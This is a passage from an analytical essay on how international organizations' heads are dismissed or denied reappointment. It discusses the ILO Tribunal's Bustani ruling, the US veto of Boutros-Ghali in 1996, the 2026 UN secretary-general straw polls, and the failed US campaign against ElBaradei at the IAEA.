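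Consideration 16 does not cover cases that fall between unfettered discretion and grave misconduct, such as a head who is honest but incompetent, too ill to work, or on such bad terms with the members that the agency stops functioning. In February 2024 the conference of the Energy Charter, a treaty on energy trade and investment, decided to end its serving secretary-general's appointment that June. It gave four months' notice and a specific reason, that the secretary-general came from Luxembourg, which was leaving the treaty, but it did not allege misconduct. If the judges meant misconduct to be the only exception, such a decision would be hard to defend unless the contract or the organization's rules allowed it.

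The judges also did not specify who the independent and impartial body should be. The Conference could hardly qualify, since its members were governments, one of which had brought the charges and campaigned for Bustani's removal. An outside panel, such as the independent inquiry he had offered to accept, would have been more suitable. Even if an inquiry had confirmed the criticisms of his budgets, they probably would not have amounted to grave misconduct.

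The judges went less far on American pressure than Bustani wanted. They wrote that the Conference "felt bound" to dismiss him at the "insistent request" of the United States. Stanič (2004), in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*, treats the insistent request as a finding of the Tribunal. But the judges did not rule on whether the members had misused their authority, because they had already found enough to decide the case. The judgment therefore does not settle whether Washington threatened the OPCW's budget.

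### When a treaty has no removal clause

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no clause on dismissal, so a natural reading is that a body that can appoint someone can also dismiss them unless the treaty forbids it. The UN system's inspectors took much the same view in their 2009 review. There are also good practical reasons for this reading, because an agency needs some way to remove a head who takes bribes or stops coming to work, and a treaty's drafters cannot foresee everything. Bustani partly agreed, accepting that a criminal or quasi-criminal offence might justify removal.

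Five weeks before the vote, the OPCW's own legal adviser had concluded that the director-general could not be removed during the term. The opinion, dated 15 March 2002, is reproduced in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002). The Convention sets the term at four years and has no provision for ending it early. It also forbids members to influence the director-general and gives the post the immunities it needs for independent work. Bustani's letter of appointment allowed him to resign but gave the organization no right to end his appointment. The members could lawfully have replaced him in 2000 by declining to renew his appointment, but they renewed it.

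The adviser presented this opinion orally to the Executive Council, and the secretariat circulated it to the Conference on 21 April, the day before the vote. Governments could therefore have known that the OPCW's lawyer thought the dismissal unlawful. They also had reason to discount the opinion, because its author worked in the secretariat that Bustani ran. Some of its reasoning is weak. For example, immunity from legal proceedings does not protect an official from dismissal. The stronger points are the fixed term and the one-sided right to resign.

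Other treaties do have removal clauses. The 1946 constitution of the International Refugee Organization, which states created after the Second World War to deal with displaced people, had one. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention could have borrowed the idea nearly half a century later. This somewhat supports the view that they left dismissal out on purpose, but they may just as well have failed to agree on a clause or never thought of one, so the omission is poor evidence of what they wanted.

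The Tribunal avoided relying on the legal adviser's view, which would have let it rule simply that the Conference had no power to dismiss anyone. Instead, the judges acknowledged the Conference's broad authority and limited how it could use that authority. This was the better course, because a complete ban on dismissal would have left the OPCW stuck with a corrupt director-general for up to four years, while an implied power to dismiss at will would have made the fixed term meaningless. But the compromise leaves uncertainty, since the judges had to construct a standard that no government had negotiated. A removal clause could have settled in advance which body decides, on what grounds, by what majority and after what kind of hearing.

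### Paying the person and restoring the office

The Tribunal set aside the Conference's decision of 22 April 2002. It ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani the salary and emoluments, except his representation allowance, he would have received between his dismissal and 12 May 2005, less what it had already paid him on his departure. It also awarded him 50,000 euros in moral damages, a twentieth of what he had claimed, and 5,000 euros in costs. The American share, at 22 percent, was about 12,100 euros of the moral damages and costs, plus 22 percent of the back pay.

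The Tribunal's Statute normally requires it to rescind an unlawful decision or order the organization to perform its obligation, and to award compensation where this is not possible or advisable. Petrović notes that the Tribunal can order an official's reinstatement. In Bustani's case, it rescinded the decision and awarded him money but did not reinstate him. He had not asked for reinstatement, so the judges did not have to consider whether it was possible.

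Reinstating Bustani would have been very difficult. The judgment came almost fifteen months after his dismissal. His term still had nearly 22 months to run, but his successor, Pfirter, had been in the post for about a year, and nobody had accused Pfirter of anything. To bring Bustani back, the OPCW would have had to remove Pfirter early, and by the reasoning of consideration 16, Pfirter had the same right to finish his term as Bustani.

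A court can compensate a dismissed official fairly accurately because it knows the salary and when the term would have ended. Restoring what the organization lost is much harder. Until his removal on 22 April 2002, Bustani believed that as head of the OPCW he could refuse a request from its largest contributor and keep his post. The organization lost that assurance when he was removed, and compensating him could not restore it. The delay also mattered, because the judgment came four months after the invasion of Iraq, which he thought was the real reason for his removal.

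Other states had an interest in the case but could not bring it before the Tribunal, which hears complaints only from officials, former officials and people who inherit their rights. Brazil and Mexico, for example, could not argue there that the dismissal had damaged an organization they helped fund. Any remedy therefore depended on what Bustani chose to ask for, and he had reasonable personal grounds for not wanting to return to an agency whose members had voted him out.

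*Casenote*, a commentary on the ruling, also focuses on the gap between the person and the office. It describes the chief official as both an employee and part of the organization's constitutional structure, and finds that the judges treated Bustani as far as possible as an employee. This seems right about the remedy, which any wrongly dismissed manager on a fixed contract might receive. It is less true of consideration 16, where the judges relied on what independence means for the organization as a whole. They had little choice but to focus on his employment, because the Tribunal has jurisdiction over terms of employment. Presenting the case as one about the balance of power between the OPCW's organs would have strengthened the argument that the Tribunal lacked jurisdiction.

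Still, the judgment gave later heads a legal argument against dismissal. Before 2003, a government could tell its allies that dismissing a director-general was a political choice for the members. Since then, an agency's lawyers have been able to warn that a bare vote of no confidence is likely to be unlawful if the agency accepts the Tribunal's jurisdiction. The warning may have some influence on governments that would rather abstain than be seen breaking the rules, but those most determined to remove someone will probably accept the cost of compensation.

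### How far the ruling reaches

Thévenot-Werner (2026), in *Report on General Principles as applied by International Administrative Tribunals*, surveyed nine such tribunals and the General Court of the European Union. She found that disputes over decisions by bodies of member states are rare, and that some tribunals have never had to rule on one. She confirms that tribunals may hear a challenge when such a body ends the appointment of an official it appointed, citing the ILO Tribunal's Judgment No. 4737 of 2024.

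Other tribunals have made little use of the Bustani judgment. *Towards a universal law governing the international civil service*, Morgan-Foster's 2026 doctoral thesis at Leiden, lists the decisions in which other tribunals have cited each judgment of the ILO Tribunal. For Bustani, it lists only one, a decision of the Commonwealth Secretariat's tribunal that also cites at least ten other ILO judgments. The list does not cover the ILO Tribunal's own later rulings, and a judgment about heads of agencies is unlikely to be cited often because they so seldom go to court.

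The idea that people at the top of an organization can use its tribunal has fared better, mostly in pension disputes. Thévenot-Werner cites a 2009 case that Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, brought against the UN pension fund's committee. The tribunal of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, dealt with a pension claim from the man appointed in 1994 to run the International Energy Agency. In 2014 the ILO Tribunal accepted that judges of the International Criminal Court were officials of that court, as Sigrid Arlen explains in a chapter of Petrović's book. States elect those judges and no director-general supervises them, so the OPCW's argument that a person without a superior cannot be an official looks weaker than it did in 2002.

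The outlook is less certain at the United Nations because, according to Thévenot-Werner, the UN Appeals Tribunal refuses to rule on the legality of resolutions by bodies of member states, even when the question arises only indirectly in a staff member's case. If the General Assembly voted to dismiss a secretary-general, a lawyer could follow the Bustani judgment and argue that the vote was an individual decision about one person's appointment, not a general resolution. It is unclear whether the Appeals Tribunal would accept that distinction.

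States can also change a tribunal's powers after losing a case. In 1994 the tribunal of the Organization of American States ruled for 557 staff members whose salaries had not kept up with the cost of living, and refused to apply the budget resolution that blocked their claim. The organization had trouble carrying out the judgment. The governments that had passed the resolution then used the General Assembly to amend the tribunal's statute so that the organization's internal law would take precedence over general principles of labour law. Thévenot-Werner considers the amendment contrary to international civil service law. The Bustani judgment rests partly on similar unwritten principles, and an organization that wanted more freedom to dismiss its head could try to limit them in the same way.

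## A second term vetoed: Boutros Boutros-Ghali, 1996

Boutros Boutros-Ghali, an Egyptian diplomat, became the first African secretary-general of the United Nations in January 1992, for a five-year term. In 1996, fourteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to give him the second term he wanted, but the United States vetoed it. The United States did this with a single vote and no compensation was owed, whereas dismissing Bustani, a much less prominent official, later took months of lobbying and 48 votes, and the OPCW had to compensate him. Every other secretary-general had served beyond a first term, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016), although that count treats the disputed extension of Trygve Lie's term in 1950 as an ordinary reappointment.

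### How one vote is enough

Simonoff (2025), in *The Process for Selecting the Secretary-General of the United Nations*, concludes that Article 97 of the UN Charter does not let the General Assembly appoint a secretary-general without the Security Council's recommendation. Simonoff, a former legal adviser at the US mission to the UN, relies on a 1950 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice interpreted similar wording about admitting new member states.

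The veto comes from Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, which the United Nations' *Voting System* reproduces. It requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members" for every Security Council decision except procedural ones, which any nine members can take. It also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only on certain decisions about settling disputes peacefully, so a government that has quarrelled with the secretary-general can still vote on the reappointment.

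The other members cannot easily avoid the veto by calling the recommendation procedural. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Decisions to recommend appointments of Secretaries-General*, examined three early lists of procedural matters and found that none included the appointment of a secretary-general. If members disagree about whether a question is procedural, the Council votes on that first, and a permanent member can veto that decision too. This "double veto" has not arisen since 1948, and in 1959 a Council president successfully ruled against the Soviet Union in a similar dispute, so its present force is uncertain. But Sievers and Daws were discussing changes to the selection process, and the choice of the person is even harder to classify as procedural.

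The UN General Assembly's *Terms of Appointment of the Secretary-General* (1946), or resolution 11(I), applies the same rules to renewals as to first appointments, so an incumbent needs a new Security Council recommendation.

### No charge and no broken contract

Refusing a further term requires no accusation, so the United States did not have to give Boutros-Ghali a reason. On 13 May 1996 Warren Christopher, the US secretary of state, visited him and said that the United States would veto his re-election. When Boutros-Ghali asked why, Christopher refused to say because he did not want to jeopardize their friendship, according to a day-by-day account of the contest by Global Policy Forum, which clearly sympathized with Boutros-Ghali.

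Boutros-Ghali's legal position was also quite different from Bustani's. Bustani had three years left on his contract when the OPCW dismissed him, so the tribunal could find a breach and calculate what he had lost. Boutros-Ghali served his full term. Resolution 11(I) allowed a second term but did not promise one, so a court could not have awarded him pay for it.

Administrative tribunals sometimes overturn a refusal to renew an ordinary employee's contract, for example if a manager acted out of spite. In such cases, the organization has made a decision that judges can set aside. The Security Council made no decision against Boutros-Ghali, because a draft resolution in his favour failed. Even if judges had found the American motive improper, they would have had nothing to annul, and they could not have recommended him in the Council's place.

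Boutros-Ghali could have argued that the veto broke Article 100, under which members promise not to try to influence the secretary-general. If a state refuses a second term to punish independent conduct, the next secretary-general has good reason to be more careful. But the Charter gives permanent members a vote on the appointment and does not require them to explain it. An official who believes a state has misused this vote cannot take the complaint to a tribunal.

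### The American decision

Before his election in 1991, Boutros-Ghali had said that he would serve only one term. By mid-1995 he was letting people know that he might want another, and many governments encouraged him. His relations with Washington were getting worse. Speaking in London in January 1996, he complained that some states made the UN ineffective by withholding money, then gave its ineffectiveness as their reason for not paying. Madeleine Albright, the US ambassador to the UN, replied that he should be "a little concerned with his choice of words". In April he published an article in the New York Times headlined "The U.S. Must Pay Its Dues".

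Global Policy Forum thinks the Clinton administration had decided to oppose Boutros-Ghali by early April, if not well before. American officials reportedly offered him a one-year extension that month if he agreed to leave afterwards, and he refused because he believed he had strong support elsewhere. He later said that Christopher's visit in May was the first direct sign that Washington was unhappy with him. This is hard to reconcile with an offer in April, unless the officials made it so delicately that he did not take it as a warning.

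On 19 June Christopher telephoned the New York Times and told it anonymously that the United States would oppose a second term. The next day the paper reported that the decision was "irrevocable" and that Washington would use its veto if necessary. When the paper reached Boutros-Ghali in Bonn for comment before publication, he announced that he would run. The Americans had consulted almost no other government beforehand, which annoyed many diplomats. In July the Organization of African Unity (OAU) endorsed him despite an American warning that Africa might lose the post if it backed him.

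Many governments hoped that Washington would change its mind after the presidential election on 5 November, and the Council put off its vote until then. The hope was reasonable because, according to Simonoff, China had vetoed Kurt Waldheim of Austria in both 1971 and 1976 before abstaining and letting him through. But after Clinton won, several European leaders wrote to him in support of Boutros-Ghali and received no reply. On 17 November Albright dined at the secretary-general's residence and offered him a foundation to run in Geneva, along with the title "Secretary General Emeritus", if he withdrew. He declined and privately found the offer offensive.

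The Council sounded out its members on 18 November. Ten of them, including China, France and Russia, sponsored a resolution recommending Boutros-Ghali for a term ending on 31 December 2001. The UN Security Council's *Summary Statement by the Secretary-General* (1996) records that the resolution received 14 votes in favour and one against, with no abstentions, in a secret ballot on 19 November. It attributes the vote against to "a permanent member", which the United Nations' *Security Council in 1996 Recommends Kofi Annan as Secretary-General* (1997) names as the United States. The Americans had reportedly asked for the secret ballot, presumably to encourage other members to vote no without having to admit it.

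The vote probably overstated his support. Members knew that the United States would veto him, so they could please the African states by voting for him without any risk that he would stay. Britain, Italy, Poland and South Korea had voted for the resolution but not sponsored it. Within two days Britain was reportedly ready to move back towards the American position. When the Council met again on 25 November, neither side wanted another vote, because the Americans feared a second humiliation and his supporters feared that he would get fewer votes.

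### Reform, money, the election and independence

The official American complaint was that Boutros-Ghali had resisted reform. Senior officials told the New York Times that he had obstructed US-led efforts to change the UN's bureaucracy. The Times largely agreed in its editorials. In June it accused him of failing to deal with an overstaffed organization and a history of wasteful management, and in November it said he had shown little interest in human rights. Global Policy Forum noted that the June editorial closely followed Washington's language, but the criticism could be fair even if the administration had encouraged it. Boutros-Ghali was also seeking a second term after saying he would not.

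His American critics also blamed him for failures in peacekeeping. Eighteen US soldiers had died in a battle in Mogadishu, the Somali capital, in October 1993, but they were under American command, so blaming him for their deaths was largely unfair. UN troops had also failed to protect civilians in Bosnia, though governments shared the blame for that. Peacekeeping was probably not the main objection, because Washington accepted Kofi Annan, who ran the UN's peacekeeping department, as his successor. It could have been the main objection only if the Americans objected to Boutros-Ghali's personal decisions and not to the department's performance.

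The administration's more practical reason was money. Boutros-Ghali said that the United States owed the UN $1.7 billion. On the day of the vote, the New York Times quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Congress would not pay while he remained in office. The Republicans had just kept control of Congress, which made the prediction believable. It was also an example of what he had complained about in January, because the United States was using its own unpaid debt as a reason to replace the person asking for payment.

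Boutros-Ghali came to believe that Clinton had sacrificed him to win votes at home. Republican candidates, including Bob Dole, Clinton's opponent, had made him a symbol of everything they disliked about the UN. In a last interview he accused Albright of promoting herself at his expense. Clinton named her secretary of state on 5 December. The election may well explain the timing of the administration's decision, but it cannot explain a veto two weeks after Clinton had won. The hostility of Congress and a reluctance to back down in public explain the veto better.

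When the Washington Times asked Boutros-Ghali in November what had turned the Americans against him, he guessed that he had been "too independent". His supporters could point to the shelling of a UN post at Qana in southern Lebanon on 18 April, which killed many refugees sheltering there. Israel called it an accident, but on 7 May he released a report by military experts who had concluded that it was deliberate. The release angered both Israel and the United States, and Christopher came to see him six days later. But if the administration had already decided against him by early April, Qana can at most have hardened its position.

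Albright's own description of the job is better evidence that his independence mattered. In September she said that the UN now needed an administrative officer in charge of reform. In October she added that the next secretary-general should not aspire to be a world leader or a prominent diplomat, as Boutros-Ghali had. Plenty of people who cared about the UN's finances could reasonably have shared this view, but it is also an objection to a secretary-general with a strong political voice. The complaints about reform and independence therefore partly overlapped, and the administration never had to separate them, as it might have had to before a court or an inquiry.

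### The search for a replacement

The United States could veto Boutros-Ghali but could not install a successor alone, so his supporters' best tactic was to offer no alternative. Washington had no candidate of its own and, according to the New York Times, avoided naming one because the other members would have rejected that person. On 25 November Legwaila Legwaila, Botswana's ambassador, told reporters that the African states had only one name on their list. If they had held out until the end of December, Washington would have had to choose between a compromise and an empty office. The leaders of France, Germany and Italy suggested a two-year extension, but Albright rejected any compromise.

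The African states gave way first because they had more to lose. Secretaries-general from other continents had each had two terms, so many governments felt that Africa was entitled to five more years. US officials repeatedly reminded the African states that the Council might look outside Africa if they insisted on someone the United States would not accept. In a letter dated 29 November, Paul Biya, the president of Cameroon and chairman of the OAU, told African governments to put forward other names, and Albright said the logjam was broken.

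No African government wanted to be the first to nominate a rival to a sitting African secretary-general. On 3 December Boutros-Ghali helped them by suspending his candidacy, though he did not withdraw it. Three days later there were four new candidates: Annan of Ghana; Amara Essy, the foreign minister of Côte d'Ivoire; Hamid Algabid of Niger; and Ahmedou Ould Abdallah of Mauritania. The Council held straw polls, with the permanent members voting on red paper. Leaked results soon showed that the contest was between Annan and Essy.

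| Straw poll, December 1996 | "Encourage" votes for Annan | "Encourage" votes for Essy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 December, first | 12 | 11 |
| 10 December, second | 10 | 7 |
| 11 December, first | 12 | 7 |
| 11 December, second | 11 | 7 |
| 11 December, third | 11 | 6 |
| 12 December | 13, then 14 | 7 |

Annan received one red "discourage" vote and Essy received two. Well-informed observers told Global Policy Forum that France was blocking Annan, whom it saw as the American candidate, while the United States and Britain were blocking the candidates from French-speaking countries. France had also threatened to veto a strong contender, Salim Ahmed Salim, the Tanzanian who headed the OAU's secretariat, because he did not speak French, so South Africa did not nominate him.

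By 12 December Annan had 14 supporters, with only France against him. Boutros-Ghali had been in the same position on 19 November, with only the United States against him. On 13 December, however, France dropped its opposition, and the Council unanimously recommended Annan. It passed a second resolution praising Boutros-Ghali's work. The UN General Assembly's *Appointment of the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (1997) dates Annan's appointment to 17 December.

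The French veto had the same legal force as the American one, so the different outcomes must have had political causes. France was blocking an African whom even Egypt, Boutros-Ghali's own country, now supported, and the Assembly was due to adjourn on 17 December. If the deadlock had continued, Africa might have lost the post and France might have lost some of its standing in Africa. The United States had already shown that it would put up with complete isolation, and it could use its unpaid dues to bargain. Albright was rumoured to have met her French counterpart on 12 December, but it is unclear whether France received anything in return for dropping its veto.

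### Ways round a veto

The Assembly has bypassed a veto once, when it extended Trygve Lie's term after the Soviet Union vetoed a second term in October 1950. The United Nations' *Article 97*, an official study of the organization's practice, sets out each side's arguments.

The Soviet Union and its allies said that an extension amounted to a reappointment, and that resolution 11(I) required the Council's recommendation for both. Supporters of the extension, including the United States, replied that the Council had recommended Lie in 1946 without specifying a term, and that the Assembly, which had chosen five years by its own resolution, could now choose eight. They also claimed that the Charter's drafters had left out the length of the term so that a veto could not prevent a re-election.

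The supporters were right that the Assembly had set the term. But if the Assembly can extend a term whenever the Council fails to agree, a secretary-general needs the Council's approval only once, and the Assembly had accepted in 1946 that the veto applied to renewals. Australia, Egypt, Iraq and Syria, none of them Soviet allies at the time, abstained because they doubted the extension was legal.

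The Assembly extended Lie's term but could not make the Soviet Union work with him. Several delegations announced during the debate that their governments would not recognize him as secretary-general. By the time he resigned in November 1952, he was under pressure from both Washington and Moscow, according to the Global Observatory's *Avoiding Deadlock in the Selection of a New UN Secretary-General* (2026).

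Repeating the 1950 manoeuvre for Boutros-Ghali would have been harder. The Council now usually puts the first and last day of the term in its recommendation, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so the Assembly can no longer say that the Council left the matter open. The majority would also have had to defy the United States, the UN's largest contributor, which was already withholding money. In 1950 the United States had been part of the majority that bypassed a Soviet veto.

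The other well-known deadlock, in 1981, ended without anyone bypassing a veto. Waldheim was seeking a third term, which no secretary-general had ever served. China vetoed him repeatedly because it wanted someone from a developing country, and the United States repeatedly vetoed his rival, Salim, whom France kept out in 1996. After 16 rounds of voting over six weeks, the Council's president, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, asked both men to step aside. He then asked the members informally which other candidates they would encourage or discourage. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru emerged as the compromise in December, shortly before Waldheim's term ended.

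Otunnu's method developed into the modern straw poll, which helps the Council find a person whom no permanent member will veto but does not protect an incumbent whom one of them wants to replace. The poll also makes opposition harder to see, because a permanent member can now end a candidacy with a red ballot instead of a veto that the UN would record. Simonoff counts the American vote of 1996 as the only formal veto in a secretary-general's selection since straw polls began.

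### The deadlock of 2026

The Security Council held its tenth straw poll of the current contest on 30 November 2026, a month before António Guterres's term ends. Rebeca Grynspan again came first, with 11 votes to encourage and four to discourage, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). She has two more votes than the nine she needs, but two of the four members against her are permanent members, which can veto her.

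Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates who entered the race late, may now be closer to winning than Grynspan, despite having fewer votes. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that eight members had encouraged her and five had discouraged her, including only one permanent member. On 20 November, three permanent members had been against her. She needs one more supporter and one permanent member to change its mind, while Grynspan needs two permanent members to change theirs. Human rights groups have objected to both candidates, but more strongly to Nusseibeh, whose country faces accusations, which it denies, of backing a paramilitary force in Sudan's civil war.

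After the tenth poll, Mike Waltz, the US ambassador, said all 15 members wanted to settle the matter this year but might have to make "contingency plans". No secretary-general has completed a term without a successor in place, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026).

Guterres could stay on for a while. The Charter does not limit the number of terms, and a Russian official has named a temporary extension as an option under consideration. An extension agreed by the Council would raise few legal problems. If the Assembly acted alone, governments would have to repeat the arguments of 1950. The Global Observatory suggests that the Assembly could rely on Uniting for Peace, a 1950 resolution that lets it recommend collective measures when a veto stops the Council from dealing with a threat to peace. This seems doubtful, since the resolution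 deals with wars and aggression, not with filling a post.

The UN could also manage with a caretaker, as it did after Dag Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961. His American assistant, Andrew Cordier, informally took charge for nearly seven weeks, over Soviet objections. The UN had a large military operation in the Congo, and Cordier had no authority to change its size, strategy or rules for using force. The Soviet Union used the gap to propose replacing the secretary-general with a committee of three, one each for the Western, communist and non-aligned states. It found too little support and eventually accepted U Thant of Burma as acting secretary-general.

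A caretaker in January 2027 would have similar problems. Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official, told The Straits Times that the organization could keep running but that nobody could make senior appointments or handle the budget. It would also be unclear who held the secretary-general's power under Article 99 to bring a threat to peace before the Council. Unless the Council and the Assembly formally appointed the caretaker, any permanent member could dispute that person's decisions from the first day, whereas no single state could remove Boutros-Ghali during his five-year term.

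## Opposition that failed: Mohamed ElBaradei, 2005

Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer, became director general of the IAEA in 1997 and wanted a third four-year term from the end of 2005. The United States, which had already forced Boutros-Ghali and Bustani out of their organizations, tried to stop him. It had no veto at the IAEA, and after months of lobbying it had apparently won over no other member of the Board of Governors. The Board reappointed ElBaradei by consensus on 13 June 2005, with American support.

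### Eleven allies

The Board has 35 members and prefers to choose a director general by consensus. The IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (1991) sets out the procedure. A serving director general who is willing to continue is automatically a candidate, but anyone else needs a nomination from a government by a fixed date. If the members agree on one candidate, the Board can make the appointment without a ballot. Otherwise they vote, and the winner needs a two-thirds majority.

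If all 35 members of the IAEA Board had voted, ElBaradei would have needed 24 votes, and 12 votes against would have stopped him. The United States therefore needed 11 allies. Abstentions would have helped it only a little. The Board leaves them out of the count, so every three would have reduced the number of opponents needed by one. With ten abstentions, the United States would still have needed eight allies.

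A minority of this size can form when the Board is divided. In the 2009 contest to succeed ElBaradei, the leading candidate, Yukiya Amano of Japan, fell one vote short of two thirds, according to The Electricity Forum's *IAEA fails to elect new head*. His rival also fell short, and the Board gave governments 28 days to propose new candidates, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN atomic watchdog re-opens chief race*. Amano eventually got the post. The United States had difficulty forming such a minority in 2005 because hardly any other Board members wanted ElBaradei to go.

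### Iraq and Iran

In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, ElBaradei reported that three months of inspections had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme (RFE/RL, *El-Baradei Set For Third Term As IAEA Chief*, 2005). The finding contradicted the American case for war, and the Iraq Survey Group, the official US inquiry after the invasion, later confirmed it (The American Prospect, 2011). His admirers sometimes overstate the finding. The Los Angeles Times' *Book review* (2011) of his memoir, *The Age of Deception*, points out that he never told the Security Council that Iraq had given up its plans for nuclear weapons, because the IAEA was not yet convinced of it.

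ElBaradei's agency also embarrassed President Bush during the 2004 election campaign. In the campaign's last days, a letter became public in which Iraq informed the IAEA that more than 340 tons of high explosives, which the agency had monitored before the invasion, had disappeared. Bush's opponent, John Kerry, repeatedly cited the letter as evidence of poor planning for the aftermath of the war.

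The dispute over Iran was harder to settle. In November 2003 ElBaradei reported that Iran had concealed nuclear activities for about two decades, but said there was "no evidence" linking them to a weapons programme. By ElBaradei's account, this infuriated John Bolton, who had run the campaign against Bustani and was still the State Department's under secretary for arms control. If the Board had formally found Iran in "noncompliance" with its obligations, the case would have gone to the Security Council, which could impose sanctions. Some Western officials thought ElBaradei should have said that Iran's violations justified such a finding.

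According to *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* (Pomper, 2005), ElBaradei answered that he had reported the cheating and that the members had to decide what to do about it. This is a sensible division of labour, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because choosing the words "no evidence" was also a judgement and made a referral harder to argue for. He later defended the wording by saying that the Americans had lost credibility by using the word "evidence" carelessly over Iraq.

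### The two-term guideline

Officially, Washington objected only to the length of ElBaradei's service. In September 2004 Secretary of State Colin Powell said he should step aside under the "Geneva rule", a guideline limiting agency heads to two terms that the ten largest contributors to international organizations had adopted some years earlier. In December Powell's spokesman said this was Washington's only reason, according to The Japan Times' *Minister turns down IAEA job offer*. The guideline did not bind the IAEA, and Powell admitted that governments had disregarded it "more often than not".

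The IAEA had never applied such a limit. Sigvard Eklund of Sweden served five terms over 20 years from 1961, and Hans Blix, also a Swede, followed with four terms over 16 years. In 1991 the Philippines asked the Board to adopt a limit of two consecutive terms, arguing that directors general had come from only two Western countries and that developing countries deserved a turn. France refused to support any limit, and Poland saw no reason why a director general should not serve several terms. Most of the governors the chairman consulted wanted to remain free to choose the best person. The proposed limit was meant to help candidates from developing countries, but in 2005 it would have removed ElBaradei, the first director general from one.

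Many Board members favoured a two-term limit in theory, RFE/RL reported, but they would not impose it on ElBaradei. Diplomats in Vienna assumed that the real US objections concerned Iraq and Iran. The United States cited his positions on both countries when it formally told the Board in April 2005 that it opposed him, according to JURIST's *IAEA postpones decision on ElBaradei reappointment after US voices opposition*. If that summary is accurate, Washington had by then stopped relying on the two-term limit alone.

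### The intercepted calls

On 12 December 2004 the Washington Post, citing three US government officials, reported that the Bush administration had dozens of intercepts of ElBaradei's telephone calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for material to use against him (Linzer 2004, *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped*). Officials who had read the transcripts said they contained no evidence of wrongdoing. Some in the administration thought the calls showed bias because he had tried to help Iran through a diplomatic crisis, while others saw only ordinary telephone diplomacy.

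Washington needed a case that would persuade 11 other governments to vote against ElBaradei. One official told Linzer that the plan was to "keep the spotlight on ElBaradei and raise the heat". Other officials anonymously accused him of hiding damaging details about Iran from the Board but offered no evidence.

The surveillance was not unusual. In early 2003 the Observer, a British newspaper, had published a secret American directive ordering more eavesdropping on UN diplomats, and a former British minister said she had read transcripts of Kofi Annan's calls. The IAEA's spokesman said the agency had always assumed such eavesdropping took place. But the head of an inspection agency has to talk privately to the governments under inspection, and a hostile reader can present almost any friendly remark as partiality. Even officials with nothing to hide have a reason to say less on the telephone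 if they know this.

Diplomats told reporters that the disclosure of the eavesdropping had damaged the American campaign against ElBaradei, and one European said, "It only reinforces ElBaradei," according to Dawn. Governments learned that the United States had listened to dozens of his calls and still had no case against him. The reaction would presumably have been very different if the calls had contained a bribe or a promise to suppress a finding.

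### No one to run against him

The State Department had begun looking for a rival months before the nomination deadline of 31 December 2004. Its first choice was Alexander Downer, Australia's foreign minister, who confirmed in mid-December that he had declined. It also considered two Japanese diplomats, who apparently declined too, as well as two South Korean officials and Sergio Duarte, a Brazilian disarmament expert. The South Koreans and Duarte were awkward choices because the IAEA was investigating suspect nuclear work in their countries. When the deadline passed, ElBaradei was the only candidate.

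A Western diplomat described the difficulty to Pomper as "a chicken or egg problem". Possible candidates wanted to know they had support before they declared, and governments would not promise support to someone who was not running. The nomination rule made this worse because a government had to put the challenger's name forward, breaking publicly with ElBaradei's supporters before it knew whether anyone would follow. The likely challengers also had a lot to lose. Downer was a serving minister, and one of the Japanese diplomats was his country's ambassador in Vienna and would have had to keep working with ElBaradei after a defeat.

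Twelve votes could block ElBaradei, but a successor, like him, would need a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes if every member voted. An American candidate could therefore help defeat him and still not get the job. Pomper reported that splits among Western governments had kept contenders from coming forward, because none could be sure of reaching two thirds.

By IAEA tradition, a candidate who falls short of two thirds stands aside for others, so in theory the United States could have defeated ElBaradei first and found a replacement afterwards, as it had with Bustani. One US policymaker told Linzer that "you can't beat somebody with nobody", but that the administration would try to disprove it. In January 2005 diplomats told the Associated Press that Washington had a new candidate waiting, whom it would present only if enough members agreed to vote against ElBaradei, according to Arms Control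 Wonk's *Rating ElBaradei* (2005). This would have spared the candidate an embarrassing defeat, but it asked governments to reject ElBaradei possibly without knowing who would replace him.

American diplomats asked 15 countries, including Britain, Canada and Australia, to help block a third term for ElBaradei, and all refused. "Everyone turned us down, even the Brits," a US policymaker told the Washington Post, in a report quoted by Arms Control Wonk's *ElBaradei to get Third Term*. Britain and other close allies believed that the administration wanted revenge for Iraq. Britain, France and Germany were also negotiating with Iran, and ElBaradei's preference for a negotiated settlement suited them. A better candidate might have attracted some votes, but these governments had reasons to keep ElBaradei whoever stood against him.

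The administration was also divided. Linzer reported that Bolton was eager to see ElBaradei go, while Powell and others doubted that the campaign was worth diplomatic effort that could have gone into persuading the Board to be tougher on Iran. Pomper (2005) reports in *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term* that Powell's chief of staff, Lawrence Wilkerson, later told Senate staff that Bolton had "overstepped his bounds". Wilkerson said Bolton went out of his way to disparage ElBaradei and warned others that they would face the full power of the United States if ElBaradei returned. Wilkerson was hardly neutral, having worked for Powell, but ElBaradei's memoir also describes Bolton as working behind the scenes to discredit the agency.

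### From postponement to consensus

After the United States declared its opposition in April 2005, the Board put off its decision until June to avoid a confrontation. American diplomats said the delay would give them time to find support. They found none, and European officials asked Condoleezza Rice, who had succeeded Powell, to settle the matter when she visited London at the start of June. She invited ElBaradei to Washington.

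AFP's *ElBaradei Re-Elected By Consensus As UN Nuclear Chief* (2005) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had decided to drop its opposition but wanted ElBaradei to change his stance on Iran. The Post had reported this by 8 June, the day before he met Rice. After the meeting, Rice's spokesman, Sean McCormack, said that ElBaradei would win if the Board voted that day, and that the United States would join a consensus to reappoint him.

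When the Board met on 13 June, Japan held up the decision for about six hours by objecting to the item's place on the agenda. The members then agreed almost at once. The General Conference approved the appointment by acclamation in September, and ElBaradei told delegates that "independence and impartiality" would continue to guide his work, RFE/RL reported.

### Whether he paid for the third term

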